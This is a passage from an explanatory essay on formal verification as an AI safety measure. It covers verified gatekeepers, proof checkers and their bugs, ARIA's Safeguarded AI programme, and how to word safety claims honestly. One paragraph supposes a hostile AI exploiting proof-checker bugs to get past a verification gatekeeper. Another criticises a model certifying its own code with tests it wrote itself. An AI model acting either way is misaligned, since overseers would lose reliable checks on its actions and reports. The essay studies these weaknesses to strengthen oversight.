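Hatfield-Dodds points out that even a small language model has billions of weights, far more than verification tools can handle. Tools that treat the weights as exact real numbers can also give wrong results, because computers round the weights.

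Under the 2024 proposal, a verifier can check the AI's output without verifying the weights or explaining the network. A constrained output layer shows that this is possible, since we can prove that its outputs satisfy the constraint without knowing anything about the network. Checking the output is harder when safety depends on perception. A program can check whether a proposed route crosses a wall on a map, but to check whether the network has overlooked a pedestrian, the program would have to find the pedestrian itself.

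Tegmark and Omohundro's second answer is to replace the network. They expect AI to extract what a trained network has learned and rewrite it, without loss of performance, as ordinary code that a verifier can check. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such code could compete with machine learning on the tasks it does best. His argument is the stronger one so far. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest a sorting algorithm as a simple test case, and recognising people in street scenes is much harder.

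He adds that AI wouldn't stay a tool that answers questions but takes no actions. Anyone could ask the tool for the best next action, carry it out automatically and repeat. A gatekeeper that checks every action would still work against such a loop, but only on machines that have the gatekeeper.

Dickson also asks how a buyer can know that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof, since it could have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. Ammann answers that cryptographic signatures can tie a proof to a particular system, but agrees that people would also have to trust the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips. Proofs about real machines are still possible, but each machine needs inspection or tamper-resistant hardware as well as a valid proof.

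### Cheaper proofs

For decades, the main practical argument against formal verification was that it took too much work. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system core whose verification took 20 person-years.

AI has weakened this argument considerably. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) verify cryptographic code in real use. One program translates the code from the programming language Rust into Lean, a language for programs and proofs. Libraries written by specialists supply the mathematical specification, and AI systems write the remaining proofs. In mathematics, Anthropic used its model Claude to produce a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean.

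None of this affects the objections about specifications and the physical world. In the safety argument for the imaginary car, a proof had already reduced the chance of "pedestrian, go" to zero. More proofs of that kind wouldn't change how often the network misses a person. Dickson had expected AI to help with proofs but saw less reason to expect help with modelling and specification.

Ammann replied that AI could help with those as well, by suggesting parts of a model or finding cases in which a specification gives a surprising result. The tests by Bortolotti and colleagues provide some evidence for this. Language models usually wrote correct formulas, but did so much less often when the description was short and they had to work out what the writer wanted. An AI can point out that a rule allows driving through a red light, but somebody has to decide what the rule should be.

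Ammann now directs Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people need to examine these most carefully.

### Where verified software has failed

Verified software can still fail when something its proof relies on is wrong. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, by Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017), examined three verified systems in which several computers work together, including IronFleet. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the developers had verified. Eleven were in unverified code that connected the verified part to things like the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two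 were in the verification tools.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes a similar case from April 2026, in which a programmer attacked a verified version of zlib, a common program for compressing data. He used fuzzing, running the program on huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it would fail. In 105 million runs, the verified code had no memory errors.

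The fuzzing found two bugs in code the proofs didn't cover. One was in a part that reads files, where some inputs could make the program stop working. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. When a program asked for an extremely large block of memory, the calculated size could exceed the largest number the computer could store and wrap around to a small one. The runtime then reserved too little space and wrote past the end of it. A Lean (2026) release note of 14 April records the fix.

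The claim "Lean proved this program was correct" is therefore true of the part with a proof but misleading about the program a user runs. The result is still impressive, because ordinary software in languages like C often has memory errors. Ammann's thesis cites a US military research programme in which other verified components, including seL4, also withstood sustained attacks by professional testers. The systems they attacked included a crewed helicopter.

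A specification can also be too weak to exclude an obvious mistake. The software newsletter Computer Things gives the example of a function called "inc" that should add 1 to a number but subtracts 1 instead. The function is still "provably correct" if the specification requires only that it take a whole number and return a whole number.

According to the newsletter, bugs in the proof checker itself are much rarer than other causes of failure. Two incidents in 2026 show that they still matter. In July, someone published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. According to a report on Openwall (2026), a computer security site, the proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check on whether a proof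 is valid. Another programmer exposed it three days later.

In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a different bug, which affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 and made a very short bogus proof of the theorem appear valid. The bug shows that a proof can pass the checker and still be invalid, though it doesn't show that Anthropic's long proof is wrong.

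One defence is to use several checkers written by different people. A Lean (2026) presentation from June lists at least four and explains that disagreements between them reveal bugs. But Nanoda, one of the independent checkers, accepted the false Collatz proof too. Agreement between two checkers is weaker evidence if both can make the same mistake, as with two drafts of a list of requirements.

Checker bugs matter more for Tegmark and Omohundro's plan than for ordinary software. A programmer who wants a correct program is unlikely to hit an obscure checker bug by accident, but a hostile AI that has to supply a proof would look for one. The AI only needs a file that the checker accepts, so it could exploit a bug even though, as Tegmark and Omohundro say, it can't prove a false theorem. A very small checker, like the one for Metamath, reduces this risk because people can examine every line.

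### When certification is worth demanding

*Position* (Kong, Zhang and Liu, 2026), a paper on certified correctness, gives three conditions under which a neural network should have a symbolic checker. The constraints must be strict and possible to write down, checking an answer must be easy compared with finding one, and mistakes must have serious consequences.

Their main example is Sudoku. AKOrN, a purely neural solver, solves only 89.5% of puzzles that have fewer clues than those it was trained on. Kong and colleagues propose putting a checker after the network. If an answer breaks a rule, the checker identifies where, and the network tries again. After a fixed number of failed attempts, a conventional solver takes over. Every answer must pass the checker or come from the solver, so no answer can break the rules, however bad the network is. The proof has the same form as the compliance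 theorem and likewise doesn't depend on the network.

A standard Sudoku puzzle has only one solution, so if the constraints include the clues, an output guaranteed to satisfy them is also guaranteed to be correct. In most tasks, an output can satisfy the constraints and still be wrong. On a map, for example, many connected routes satisfy the requirements, but few are optimal.

Even for Sudoku, the guarantee assumes that the system has read the clues correctly. Kong and colleagues say this themselves: they credit NeurASP, which reads digits from images and solves the puzzle with logic, with 100% compliance "given perceived inputs". If a network reads each digit with 99% accuracy and makes its mistakes independently, it reads all 36 clues on a board correctly with probability

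0.99³⁶ ≈ 0.70.

So about 30% of the boards would contain a misread clue. Many of these would have no solution, and the solver would report that, which is a useful warning. For the rest, the solver would return a correct solution to the wrong puzzle.

Kong and colleagues also consider the objection that real constraints are messier than those of Sudoku. In drug discovery, they suggest, a program could enforce the known rules of chemical bonding while a network estimates whether a molecule is toxic. They call this partial certification and argue that it is better than none. That is true as long as the certificate is limited to the bonding rules, because a molecule can obey all of them and still be toxic.

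They are less careful with another example. Their table of certified results includes a language model that raised its score on a set of programming problems from 80% to 91% by testing its own code. The model wrote those tests itself, so passing them certifies very little. Their own first condition for certification is that someone has stated the constraints independently of the answer.

### What became of the largest programme

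ARIA launched Safeguarded AI to turn the 2024 proposal into working systems. According to Ammann's thesis, ARIA originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper.

The programme has since changed direction. ARIA cancelled an £18m project to develop specialised AI for the purpose and moved the money to tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's first director, David Dalrymple, explained that ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that they would soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. The 2026 thesis adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society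 more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA lists a budget of £59m and now invites teams to build security software whose main properties have machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each verified system.

ARIA still lists power grids, medical devices and other physical systems as later targets in its thesis, and it doesn't say that world models proved unworkable. But the programme has begun with software, where the critics' objections are weakest, because software has exact rules and a specification such as "nobody gets in without a valid key" is fairly easy to write. The separate team's attacks also make sense given the zlib and IronFleet cases, because attacks can reach the parts that the proofs leave out.

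### How to word a safety claim

The phrase "provably safe" doesn't specify what was proved, so an honest claim also states the property, the component that has it, the assumptions behind the proof, and who or what checked the proof.

For example, a company that sells file-compression software could claim that its decompression code never causes a memory error on files of up to 100 megabytes. It would state that the proof assumes a correct compiler and a program that does one thing at a time, and name the proof checker that accepted it. A reader can then see that the claim doesn't cover larger files, programs that do several things in parallel, or wrong answers that cause no crash.

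The table applies the same four parts to the imaginary car.

| Part of the claim | Too vague | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Property | "The car is safe" | The final output never combines "pedestrian" with "go" |
| Component | "Our AI" | The constrained output layer in version 2.1 of the driving software |
| Assumptions | None given | The compiled program matches the code in the proof, and the computer runs it correctly |
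| Checked by | "Mathematically proven" | Two independently written proof checkers, with their version numbers, and an outside engineer who compared the formula with its description in English |

The engineer is there because a proof checker can't verify that the formula expresses what the company meant. Version numbers let a reader find out later whether a checker had a bug like those of July and September 2026.

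Most people who hear the claim will want to know whether the car stops for pedestrians, so the company should add what the proof leaves out and what other evidence it has. With the invented test results from the earlier safety argument, the full statement could read:

"We have proved that whenever our software reports a pedestrian, it also outputs 'stop'. The proof does not cover pedestrians the software fails to detect. In 3,000 independent encounters on city streets in daylight, it missed none, so we are 95% confident that it misses at most 0.1% under those conditions. We have not tested it at night or in snow."

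After the company retrains the network, it can keep using the proof, because the proof doesn't depend on the weights, but it has to repeat the 3,000 encounters.
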